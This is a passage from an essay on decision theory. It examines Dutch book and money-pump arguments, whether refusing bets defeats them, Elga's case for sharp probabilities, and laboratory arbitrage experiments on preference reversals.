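That correctly describes someone who hasn't finished thinking about her price. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished this case from one in which the opinion itself is indeterminate, and Vicig and Seidenfeld use an urn to show the difference. A third of the chips are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had definite but undiscovered probabilities, the first preference would imply a probability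 below one third for black, and the second would imply the same for yellow. Both can't be true, because the two probabilities must add up to two thirds. Someone whose opinion is indeterminate, and who chooses the bet with the better worst case, can have both preferences.

### Refusing to bet

Even an agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.6 can keep its money by turning down the tickets. The encyclopedia's article on Dutch books grants this and warns that agents do not always accept bets they consider fair or favourable. The philosopher Henry Kyburg was among the doubters. Vicig and Seidenfeld recall his debates with Levi over how to connect de Finetti's premises with his conclusions. Levi reasoned forwards from the premises, and Kyburg backwards from the conclusions.

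An agent might also accept either of two bets but not both. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on one bet but not $4 on two. The Dutch book argument rules this out with what some call the package principle, for which Bradley refers readers to Schick's 1986 article. Rabinowicz's point that only piecemeal decisions expose a competent agent to exploitation applies to Dutch books too. Levi, by contrast, accepted Dutch book arguments when all the bets are available at once but thought they had no force when the bets are spread over time.

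Hájek raised a different problem, which is that an opponent who can choose the sides can also choose them in the agent's favour. If he buys both tickets at $0.60 each instead of selling them, the agent receives $1.20, pays out $1 and gains $0.20 whatever happens. Hájek called this a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to break them.

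His solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent that considers rain 50% likely would then buy both tickets at $0.40 each and gain $0.20. Orderly agents can therefore benefit from generous offers too, but only disorderly ones are open to a sure loss.

A behaviourist could answer the refusals by denying that the agent has the beliefs in question. On this view, confidence depends only on willingness to bet, so someone who claims to be 60% confident of rain but won't pay 50 cents for the ticket isn't 60% confident. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) considers this and five other ways of linking confidence to betting, and argues that none of them makes all the premises of the Dutch book argument true. Someone may be confident of rain and still refuse to bet because she dislikes gambling.

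Another response is to consider only agents that can't refuse to bet. Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that breaking the probability axioms is irrational when one has to bet, and that this conclusion extends to other situations. An agent that must take one side of every bet faces a closed menu, but unlike the tenant whose rent went up, it is safe from a guaranteed loss if its betting quotients obey the axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at such quotients guarantees the agent a loss.

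An agent that has to name prices does well to name coherent ones, but it doesn't follow that its beliefs should match them. Bradley points out that if we forced someone to use only betting quotients of 0 and 1, she could avoid a Dutch book only by treating every event as certain or impossible, but this wouldn't show that she should be certain about everything. Similarly, if someone has to name a price for a bet on a mathematical claim that is either provable or refutable, any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss. Guessing 0 or 1 might therefore be the best policy, even when her evidence supports being only half confident.

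### A fair price as a judgement

Many defenders of the argument reply that nobody needs to place the bets. An agent that regards $0.60 as a fair price for each ticket judges both purchases fair, though together they cost $1.20 and return $1. That judgement is mistaken whether or not the agent buys anything, which is roughly why Lewis thought that refusing to bet didn't solve the problem. De Finetti didn't mean the betting literally either, and he and Savage conceded that no real person would accept all the bets his theory requires.

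This defence has its own difficulties. A person who is half confident of a mathematical claim may know that $0.50 can't be a fair price for a $1 bet on it, because the bet is worth either $1 or nothing. The bus passenger may also judge two bets fair individually but not together. The philosopher David Christensen later restricted his version of the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally. Critics reply that the restricted argument finds fault with a combination of beliefs and preferences, not with the beliefs alone.

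The defence is a good answer to someone with prices of 0.6 and 0.6 who refuses to buy, but it doesn't answer Smith. In *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996), Christensen describes a betting quotient as the odds at which the agent would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet. Someone who regards $0.40 as only the most she would pay isn't indifferent between buying and selling at that price, so she hasn't judged it fair to sell two tickets for $0.80 and owe $1. To fault her, one would first have to show that she ought to have a fair price.

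### What refusing can cost

De Finetti and Savage thought they could show this by describing what Smith's agent would miss. A seller offers 200 tickets. The first hundred cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros (Vicig and Seidenfeld updated the currency), and each pays 100 euros if some event A happens. The other hundred have the same prices but pay 100 euros if A doesn't happen.

| | Agent with a probability of 0.63 | Agent with an interval from 0.53 to 0.73 |
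|---|---|---|
| Tickets on A | 63 | 53 |
| Tickets against A | 37 | 27 |
| Total cost | 2,719 | 1,809 |
| Gain if A happens | 3,581 | 3,491 |
| Gain if A doesn't happen | 981 | 891 |

The agent with the interval is 90 euros worse off whether or not A happens, because it doesn't buy twenty tickets that together cost 910 euros and are certain to pay 1,000. Ten of them pay if A happens and ten if it doesn't.

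Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that de Finetti and Savage have given the agent the wrong decision rule. Comparing each ticket with not buying it makes sense for an agent with a single probability, but an agent with an interval should compare whole combinations of tickets and reject any that does worse than another whatever happens. It could then buy the same tickets as the agent whose probability is 0.63. But this reply is easiest to apply when all the tickets are offered at once.

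### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines Sally, who cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and considers rain somewhere between 10% and 80% likely. She knows in advance that she will be offered Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B, and that her opinion about the rain won't change in between.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Average gain at 10% | Average gain at 80% |
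|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

If p is the probability of rain, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. Someone who assigns rain a single probability will accept A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. She needn't accept both. If p is 90%, for example, B alone is worth $12.50 on average, which is better than the certain $5 from accepting both.

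Each bet is equivalent to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25, which is a quotient of 0.4. Elga's bets are therefore the earlier pair of tickets at 0.4 each, except that the stakes are 25 times as large and the agent now buys them. Sally would pay up to 0.1 for a bet on rain and 0.2 for one against it, so she may turn down both and miss a guaranteed $5. This can happen with any interval. If Sally thought rain was between 50% and 52% likely, someone could offer her $1 tickets at $0.505 for rain and $0.485 for no rain, and she might miss a guaranteed cent.

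Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation will accept at least one bet. He then argues that no good rule for choosing with intervals has this result.

| Rule | What it implies for Sally | Elga's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Any bet that some probability in the interval supports refusing is optional | She may refuse both | Refusing both is irrational |
| Use the midpoint, 45% | She accepts both | If the evidence doesn't fix an exact probability, it shouldn't fix exact prices |
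| Refusing A narrows her interval to 60–80% | She must then accept B | She has no new evidence about rain |
| Refusing A commits her to accepting B | She must then accept B | Her plan makes no difference to the money |
| Each refusal is rational, but the pair isn't | She must not refuse both | Her past refusal makes no difference to the money either |

The narrowing rule would have strange effects outside betting. If Sally could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, the rule would require her to become more confident of rain once she put on the poncho, even though she knows her clothes don't affect the weather.

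Elga argues against the last two rules by comparing a situation where Sally has refused A with one where A was never offered. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both, and Sally cares only about those consequences, so he concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both.

The argument is still read outside decision theory. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, cites it against the claim that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring one action to another. That claim relies on unsharp probabilities.

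### Replies to Elga

The boldest reply is that refusing both bets can be rational. Levi accepted this consequence of his own theory, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against it and can only ask readers to imagine such an agent vividly. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They also note, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), that an argument like his would show that no two goods are incommensurable. Someone who can't rank an apple against an orange may pass up a better fruit through a series of individually reasonable refusals, but few would conclude from this alone that she must be able to rank them.

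Others accept that Sally should take at least one bet and look for a rule that makes her do so. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that at least one model with intervals satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, measured by the lowest average gain across the interval. If Sally looks ahead, she reasons as follows:

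1. If she has accepted A, refusing B would leave her with A alone, which could be worth as little as −$5 on average. Accepting B would give her a certain $5, so she would accept it.
2. If she has refused A, accepting B could be worth as little as −$7.50 on average. Refusing it would leave her with nothing gained or lost, so she would refuse.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to $5, and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts A.

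Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule escapes his criticisms, though he had earlier claimed that it could allow an agent to refuse both bets. But he notes that the rule has odd consequences, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. It also sets the most Sally would pay for a bet on rain alone at exactly 0.1, so someone who objected to the midpoint rule for being too exact may not like this one much better.

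A third reply is that past refusals are relevant. Elga's comparison of the two Sallys relies on the same idea as Decision-Tree Separability, and the case resembles that of Ana and Bea, who had the same options but different histories. Under Petersen's rule, Sally may plan to take A, B or both, but not neither, because she prefers both to neither. So if she refuses A, she must accept B. Elga objects that a ban on breaking plans is no more plausible than a ban on breaking mirrors, unless Sally minds breaking plans. But following the plan never requires her to act against a preference, since she has no preference between accepting and refusing B. I think Elga's objection shows that it is hard to explain why she *must* follow the plan, not that she has any reason to abandon it.

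Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction would also give the result Elga wants. Refusing A could lead to refusing both bets, which is worse than accepting both, while accepting A can't lead to anything worse than refusing it could. Sally must therefore accept A. Here precaution doesn't make her give up anything she prefers, whereas in the pump it makes the woman pay for her own apple. But if Sally is certain that she would accept B after refusing A, it is again unclear what she has to guard against.

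### When refusing is the mistake

An agent can avoid a money pump by refusing every offer, but in Elga's case refusing every offer is the agent's mistake. Sally ends with what she had at the start, so she has only forgone a benefit, which Gustafsson doesn't count as a sign of irrationality. Elga's premise therefore needs a wider standard of irrationality. The suggestion that forgone benefits count when the number of possible endings is finite would be enough, since Sally has only four possible endings.

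We can turn Elga's case into a money pump by changing what Sally holds. Suppose she has two tickets, one paying $25 if it rains and the other $25 if it doesn't. Someone offers her $10 for the first and then $10 for the second. By her own estimates, the first is worth between $2.50 and $20 on average and the second between $5 and $22.50, so the permissive rule allows her to sell each. If she sells both, she gives up a guaranteed $25 for $20.

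The status-quo rule has her refuse these offers, so she keeps her $25. It also has her refuse Elga's offers when she starts with no tickets, so she misses out on $5. Someone with a single probability for rain would never sell both tickets in the first case and would always buy at least one in the second, because at least one ticket is worth $12.50 or more to her.

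## Possible exploitation as evidence of irrationality

Sally may be willing to accept only $20 for two tickets that are certain to return $25, but she may never meet anyone who wants to buy them. Someone with cyclic preferences may likewise never meet a persistent ice cream seller or a department head who takes bribes. It is unclear why a loss that never happens should count against anyone's beliefs or preferences.

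On the practical reading of these arguments, being exploitable is a disadvantage, like having a weak lock on one's door. On the diagnostic reading, it is evidence of a fault that the agent has even if no one ever exploits it.

### A cost or a symptom

If exploitability is bad because of the losses it can lead to, how bad it is depends on the expected loss. Suppose Mr. S. has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting someone who would get $50 out of him. His expected loss is a two-hundredth of a cent, which gives him little reason to rethink his career preferences. The version of the Upfront Money Pump that opens with a demand for $1,000,000.02 would raise this to about a dollar, but in practice almost anyone would walk away from a demand that large. Derek Parfit also objected that cyclic preferences may have good effects, which we would have to weigh against the losses.

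The loss can be unlikely even when the exploiter turns up. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes someone who gives a probability of 1/1,001 to each of 1,000 possibilities, exactly one of which will come true. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so an opponent can guarantee a profit by buying from her, at about the price she considers fair, a ticket on every possibility that pays $1 if it comes true. But if there is only a 99% chance that she will sell any given ticket, independently of the others, she will sell all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts, and lose about a tenth of a cent when she does.

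David Lewis favoured the diagnostic reading. He made his remark about refusing Dutch books in *Why conditionalize?*, which he wrote as a course handout in 1972. In the passage, which Levy quotes, Lewis says that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", but that it is irrational to hold contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, whether or not doing so is risky.

The fault in a money pump is harder to identify. Mr. S. regards each of three swaps as an improvement, although together they return him to where he started. This is a contradiction only if a series of improvements must add up to an improvement, which a defender of cyclic preferences denies. Lewis's case relies on a similar assumption, the package principle, that the value of a pair of bets is the sum of their separate values.

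An inability to choose from the whole cycle, as when Mr. S. has a single choice among three jobs, is another suggested fault, but an agent can be exploitable without it. Rabinowicz distinguishes "vicious" cycles, in which no option is choice-worthy, from "benign" ones, in which at least one is. His pump with repeated offers works against agents with either kind of cycle, because it presents only two options at a time.

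### Why luck should not matter

Gustafsson uses the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to argue that preferences are irrational if they could lead to a certain kind of loss, even if they never do. Under this principle, preferences are irrational if there is any possible case in which they force an agent to be irrational, because there is no "rational luck". Suppose two professors have the same cyclic preferences, but only one has a corrupt department head. It would be strange if only that professor's preferences were irrational, since the two differ only in who employs them. Similarly, brakes that fail on steep hills are faulty even if the car is only driven on flat roads.

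For this reason, Gustafsson doesn't claim that money pumps are common, that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects, or that orderly preferences are useful.

But the thought about luck shows only that the two professors' preferences are either both rational or both irrational. We could also say that both have rational preferences and that the unlucky one chose badly. The principle avoids this by requiring that the preferences *force* the violation. If the unlucky professor could rationally have refused to pay, we should blame his choice instead of his preferences. Blaming his preferences therefore depends on the assumptions that rationally require him to pay, including backward induction and Decision-Tree Separability.

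### Does the principle allow closed menus?

The principle covers every possible situation, including those in which the agent can't keep what it has, but it doesn't imply that the tenant whose rent went up is irrational. By itself, it implies only that preferences that are irrational in one situation are irrational in all others. Another principle has to establish that they are irrational in one situation, and in money-pump arguments the Principle of Unexploitability does this. That principle doesn't apply to the tenant, because she couldn't keep paying her old rent, so her loss isn't evidence that her preferences are irrational.

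A choice from a closed menu can still be evidence of irrationality if it violates a different requirement. The argument that gives Mr. S. a single choice among three jobs relies on a rule against choosing an option when one prefers another that is available. That rule applies whether or not he can refuse all three jobs. So whether a closed menu is a fair test depends on the requirement. "Never end up worse off than you started" is a bad requirement because a robber could make anyone violate it.

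### The pump has to be possible

The principle covers only possible situations, so Gustafsson has to assume that someone could face the pump. He calls this a substantial assumption, since some outcomes may not be able to occur in the order a pump requires.

Suppose a woman has her grandfather's watch and cares that it has never left the family. In the Standard Money Pump, she would trade it away and later buy it back. But she would then have a watch that had left the family, which isn't her original holding minus a payment. The Standard Money Pump is therefore impossible for a cycle that includes her original holding. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because she pays at the first offer and keeps the watch throughout.

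Preferences that depend on the menu cause more trouble, as in the case of Maurice and his trips. The more an outcome's description includes about the choices that led to it, the fewer decision trees it can appear in. For example, an agent might care about having A "without ever having received an offer for it", which becomes impossible once an exploiter makes an offer for A. Gustafsson replies, as he does with Maurice, by restricting which differences between outcomes an agent may rationally care about. His claim that the pump is possible therefore depends partly on a view about which preferences are reasonable.

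He also discusses a cycle from population ethics. Many people rank three possible populations as follows, preferring each to the next and the last to the first:

- **A:** a large number of people with excellent lives.
- **Z:** the same people and very many more, all with lives barely worth living.
- **A+:** the same people as in Z. Those from A have excellent lives, but the additional people are slightly worse off than in Z.

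To set up a pump, an exploiter would need several ways of bringing the same additional people into existence. This would be impossible if each person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced them. Gustafsson rejects this view by comparing birth with death. We don't think a given person could have died in only one way, so he sees no reason to think they could have come into existence in only one way.

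It would be odd if the rationality of ranking populations in a circle depended on whether someone could exploit it. If exploitability is only a symptom of irrationality, the absence of a possible pump doesn't show that the preferences are rational. They might have the same fault as any other cyclic preferences, though we would need another argument to show it.

### When the circumstances are at fault

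Rabinowicz accepts that someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited despite foresight, but he denies that this alone proves the preferences irrational. He thinks we should also ask whether an attitude is well grounded. Suppose someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers one box to another if she likes its shade of one colour better and sees no difference between the boxes in the other two colours. This sensible rule can give her cyclic preferences, because differences in shade that are too small to see can add up to a visible one.

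He supports his view with the principle of Reflection, which requires people to trust their future opinions. If a woman supposes that she will be 50% confident of something tomorrow, then on that supposition she should be 50% confident of it today. But she has good reason to violate this principle if she is about to take a drug that makes people too doubtful.

Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the drug will lower her confidence that a certain train will run to 50%. On the supposition that it does, she is now 75% confident that the train will run. A bookmaker makes three offers:

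1. Today, a $1 ticket that pays $5 if her confidence falls to 50%.
2. Today, a $15 ticket that pays $20 if the train runs, with a full refund if her confidence doesn't fall.
3. Tomorrow, if her confidence has fallen, $10 for a promise to pay him $20 if the train runs.

Each offer is fair by her opinions when he makes it. If she accepts them all, she ends up a dollar poorer whether or not her confidence falls. If it doesn't fall, she loses $1 on the first ticket and gets her $15 back. If it does, she gains $4 on the first ticket but loses $5 by buying a bet on the train for $15 and selling the same bet for $10.

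Refusing today's tickets doesn't help her if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer anyway, because she knows she would accept it. If he also adds a few cents to each offer to make it better than fair, refusing today only costs her those few cents. She therefore accepts all three offers, although she could have kept her money by refusing them all. Her distrust of the drug was still reasonable, so Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability by itself doesn't prove irrationality.

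He admits that one can resist the comparison. The woman expects her judgement to get worse, while an agent in a money pump expects its preferences to stay the same. Without the drug, she would lose nothing, so we can blame her loss on the doubts the drug causes. We can't blame the loss of an agent with cyclic preferences on any such later change.

His other example is a married couple who share their property, including a car. She prefers a van to the car and the car to a boat, while he prefers the boat to the van. An exploiter gets her to trade the car for the van, him to trade the van for the boat, and her to trade the boat for the car, with a small payment each time. Neither has cyclic preferences, and each trades sensibly, yet the couple end up with the car they started with and less money. Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times is in much the same position. In his view,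 self-control over time is desirable, but rationality doesn't require it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the couple disagree about the van and the boat, while someone with stable cyclic preferences holds all of those preferences at every moment.

The fault might also lie in how the agent responds to its attitudes. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* imagines someone who eats only leaves and mud for a week whenever he falls in love. We would criticise his diet, not his falling in love. One could reply that acting on one's preferences is different, because rationality requires it. But according to the essay, rationality doesn't require anyone to act on irrational attitudes. If the money-pump argument succeeds, the agent's preferences are irrational, so it should correct them before acting and was never required to pay.

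We can avoid this difficulty by arguing by contradiction. Suppose the cyclic preferences are rational. A rational agent with these preferences would act on them and pay for something it could have kept for free. That is irrational, so the supposition must be false. This argument doesn't have to assume that an agent would act on irrational preferences.

### Finding the fault without the bets

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, tries to explain what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs themselves. Ramsey and de Finetti had defined degrees of belief through betting preferences, which made inconsistent beliefs a kind of inconsistent preference. Christensen objects that beliefs are also connected to other beliefs. For example, someone who is confident of rain will normally be at least as confident of "rain or snow". He argues that Dutch book arguments are interesting only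 because this connection can fail, and that the connection between confidence and betting can then fail too. He also imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it would never want to bet.

His own version of the argument has three steps:

1. Other things being equal, a degree of belief justifies regarding certain odds as fair. Someone who is two-thirds confident of rain should regard risking $200 to win $100 on rain as fair.
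2. If one can work out in advance how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with those odds.
3. If someone's beliefs justify regarding each of these odds as fair, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

The argument does not require anyone to place a bet, so the option to decline does not undermine it. A person may turn down fair bets because she dislikes risk, but her beliefs are still at fault if they support defective odds. However, someone who rejects the package principle will question the third step. Christensen says that the argument is far from a conclusive proof.

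His version also helps explain why the woman who distrusts the drug has done nothing wrong. The three offers are all fair only if some are judged by her opinions today and others by her opinions tomorrow, and critics of Dutch book arguments that extend over time point out that these two sets of opinions needn't be consistent.

The connection between belief and preference is disputed. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that preferences don't clearly belong to the study of what we should believe. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, considers the Dutch book argument unsuitable for justifying a rule about beliefs and appeals to their accuracy instead. Defenders of money-pump arguments can't easily appeal to accuracy unless preferences can also be accurate or inaccurate.

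We could adapt Christensen's approach to preferences by asking which trades a set of preferences supports. Cyclic preferences support each trade in the Standard Money Pump, considered alone, and together the trades turn A into A−. Foresight would then be irrelevant, because we would be judging the preferences by the trades they support, not by what the agent does. But a preferential gap supports neither trade in the Single-Souring Money Pump, since the woman doesn't prefer the orange to the apple or the ten-cent apple to the orange. This approach therefore gives much less reason to criticise incomplete preferences than cyclic ones.

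### Which refusals matter

How much the option to refuse helps depends on whether exploitability is a cost or a symptom.

| Objection | If exploitability is a cost | If it is a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters are rare | The expected cost is small | Makes no difference |
| The agent can avoid exploiters | There is little or no cost | The fault remains |
| The agent can rationally refuse to go along once it is in the pump | It need not lose anything | The pump doesn't show that the preferences are irrational |
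| The agent can change its preferences | It avoids the loss | This concedes that the original preferences were at fault |
| Nobody could set up the pump | The pump costs nothing | The pump is no evidence either way |

Avoiding exploiters is different from refusing an offer inside a pump. If Mr. S. never speaks to the department head, he keeps his money, but we can still ask what his preferences would require him to do if they met. An agent that can rationally refuse inside the pump has a better defence, because its preferences don't force it to do anything irrational. Foresight gives an agent with cyclic preferences this defence in the Standard Money Pump. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent, unlike the woman with the apple, also needs an argument that acting against a preference can be rational.

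## People and markets: how often exchanges can be declined

To run a money pump on a real person, an exploiter would need several things at once:

- **The goods.** He has to supply every item in her cycle and take back what she gives up. Mr. S.'s department head could do this because he controlled all three posts.
- **Knowledge of the cycle.** Someone who holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will swap A for C but not for B. An exploiter who guesses the wrong direction gets nowhere, and if she looks ahead, he also has to know how she reasons.
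- **Something to stop her refusing.** One refusal ends the Standard Money Pump. So either she doesn't look ahead, or refusing costs her something, or the offer comes back.
- **Stable preferences.** She has to go on wanting the same things after she notices that she is losing money.
- **A margin.** Her payments have to cover his time and the cost of the trades.

Cases that meet all five conditions are hard to find. The person who started the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* reports failing to think of a single convincing case after months of trying. One suggested explanation is that the gains are too small to be worth an exploiter's effort. Another is that people recognise this kind of scheme and tell the schemer to go away. A separate forum post, *Money pumping*, adds that when a trader doesn't return to exactly the same situation, the exploiter can collect only once and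 may never get another chance. Mr. S., for example, probably changes jobs no more than once every few years.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, think that ordinary people meet transparent money pumps only in confidence tricks. They suggest that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protect people more than consistent preferences do. Such a habit works like a crude status-quo rule and requires no foresight. It protects even people with cyclic preferences, provided that ignoring the offer leaves them with what they had.

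### When doing nothing has a price

With a closed menu, a person can't keep the current holding. In other cases, a person can keep it only by spending time, effort or money. The table separates these cases from closed menus and from ordinary offers.

| Situation | If she does nothing | Can she keep what she had? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her lease ends and the landlord will renew only at a higher rent | She has to move out | No | Closed menu |
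| Her insurer raises the premium and won't negotiate | She pays more | No | Closed menu |
| Her insurer raises the premium but restores the old one for customers who phone | She pays more | Yes, for the cost of a call | Costly refusal |
| A magazine charges her for another year unless she cancels | She pays for another year | Yes, she can keep her money by cancelling | Costly refusal |
| She has a crate of ripe strawberries and no freezer | They rot | No | Closed menu |
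| A rival firm's job offer lapses on Friday | She stays in her present job | Yes, at no cost | Ordinary offer |

A deadline alone therefore doesn't force anyone to trade. The job offer puts her under pressure, but she loses nothing she already has if she lets it lapse. The strawberries are different because they spoil if she keeps them. She can eat them, sell them cheaply or let them rot, so she can end up worse off even without an exploiter.

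When refusing is burdensome, the choice is, strictly speaking, a small closed menu, like Jones's ten minutes in the cold. But the burden of refusing limits how much a seller can get from someone with orderly preferences. Suppose the magazine costs $60 a year, and cancelling takes half an hour that a subscriber values at $15. If she doesn't want the magazine, she will cancel and lose $15 worth of time. If she pays the full $60 anyway, something else must explain it, most likely that she forgot to cancel.

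When refusing offers is burdensome, people with orderly preferences can also look as if they were in a money pump. Suppose a salesman is going to call ten times, and a householder would pay a dollar to avoid each call. She might sensibly pay him $5 to stay away. To an observer, this resembles the opening offer of the Upfront Money Pump, but she is paying to avoid his calls, and anyone who disliked them as much would do the same.

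Several of the forum thread's near-examples involve trades that are hard to decline. One contributor describes people who take out a high-interest loan every month, for years, to get their salary two weeks early. They could stop borrowing for good if they went short for a few months, but declining even the next loan means two hard weeks. Another contributor replies that this fits a consistent, if extreme, preference for having money sooner. A third describes an acquaintance who would buy a games console, be unable to pay the rent, sell the console at a loss, and do the same again a few months later. This comes closer to a money pump, since he ends up where he started with less money. But by the time he sells, keeping the console might mean losing his home, and other contributors attribute the pattern to bad budgeting. These are anecdotes, but each has a simpler explanation than cyclic preferences.

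### Experiments that compelled the trades

Because natural cases are scarce, economists have built money pumps in the laboratory. They start from preference reversal, which the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered. People choose between two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize, and also put a price on each. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

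In an interview after one of her experiments, Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a student. He had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, each with a small possible loss, but he priced the safer bet at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. She sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safer one, and bought that back for 401, which left her 149 points ahead. He agreed to every step, though he remarked halfway through that he was losing money. He could have refused at any time, but the trades were hypothetical, so he lost nothing by agreeing. When she pointed out that he could avoid the loss by lowering his price for the riskier bet to 399 or less, he said he would be doing it "just to make myself look rational".

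Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran a money pump with real money. Braga (2003) reviews the experiment in detail in *Preference Reversal*. Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve, then repeated both tasks. In the arbitrage treatment, they knew that the experimenter could make any transaction with them that matched their answers, but nobody told them about the pump. Someone who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the riskier bet at $5 would have to buy the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for $3, losing $2 of her initial $7.

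| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| With arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The size of a reversal is the difference between the two prices, which is the amount the experimenter could take. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone has exploited them. The sizes of the reversals support this better than their frequency does. The arbitrage group started out reversing more often than the other group, and the two were almost level by the second run, so part of its decline may just be regression to the mean.

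Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, isolated the money pump. Their 83 participants each saw three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. They said which bet in each pair they preferred and gave a "fair" price for each bet, knowing that they would have to make any trade consistent with their answers. Whenever a participant's answers were inconsistent, the experimenter took them through one cycle of trades and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until their prices matched their choices.

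Braga reports that 29 people reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Braga's figures add up to 16 people reversing on the second pair and 7 on the third. Of the 40 people who had lost money on one of the first two pairs, one reversed on the third, compared with six of the 43 who had not. The effect of losing money seems to have lasted at least for the length of a session.

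Neither experiment let anyone refuse a trade. Loomes and colleagues describe Chu and Chu's participants as "compelled" to make losing trades. Their situation differed from the tenant's closed menu because a person whose choices and prices agreed would have lost nothing. Participants could also protect themselves by changing their answers in advance, but someone who really had the preferences she reported could do this only by misreporting them.

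The compulsion also mattered because each participant gave a single price for each bet and then had to buy or sell at it, as in the two-sided betting requirement of Dutch book arguments. Suppose a woman wouldn't sell the riskier bet for less than $5 or the safer one for less than $3, but wouldn't pay more than $2.50 for either. If she may refuse to buy at $5, the experimenter can get only $2.50 for the riskier bet and must later pay $3 for the safer one, so he loses 50 cents. Berg and colleagues also ran treatments with a different method of setting prices, partly to address the concern that buying and selling prices differ, and got much the same results. But their arbitrage still required people to buy at prices they had named.

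### Did anyone have a cycle?

The woman's answers form a kind of cycle if her prices and her choices express the same preferences. She then prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, is indifferent between the riskier bet and $5, prefers $5 to $3, and is indifferent between $3 and the safer bet. But when she names a price, she may start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the low chance of winning it, a mistake she may not make when she chooses directly.

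Most of the evidence favours an explanation like this. Braga's review finds that intransitive preferences play only a minor part in preference reversal, which occurs mainly because people respond differently to the two kinds of question. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, also conclude that intransitive choice is not the main cause. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, looked for cycles more directly, in choices involving a safer bet, a riskier bet and cash, and found that models without cycles could account for their data. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, argue from a reanalysis of earlier experiments that when the payments give people a reason to answer truthfully, stable preferences with some random error fit the results as well as any model could.

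The arbitrage experiments mostly show that people can lose money through inconsistent answers. They are weaker evidence of how someone with stable cyclic preferences would behave, because we can't be sure that any of the participants had them.

It is also unclear what the participants learned. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices that nobody could exploit, including some with experiences as prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing by lowering their prices. Loomes and colleagues report that in a later study by Cherry and Shogren, hypothetical examples of a money pump had a similar effect without anyone losing real money. Lower prices make a person harder to exploit, but they needn't be closer to what she thinks the bets are worth. In Chu and Chu's design, nobody played the bets, so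 the participants only had reason to care whether their answers were consistent.

The cause of the change hardly matters to an exploiter, though. His victims gave different answers after one or two losing rounds, so they didn't meet the condition that preferences stay fixed. Chu and Chu made the losses about as obvious as they could be, and an exploiter might hide them better by spacing the trades out or taking payment in something other than money.

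### Markets where people can keep what they have

Some economists expect people to learn the same lesson in ordinary markets, where no one is forced to trade. Loomes and colleagues call this the market discipline hypothesis. They point out that a market can correct only mistakes that cause someone a loss.

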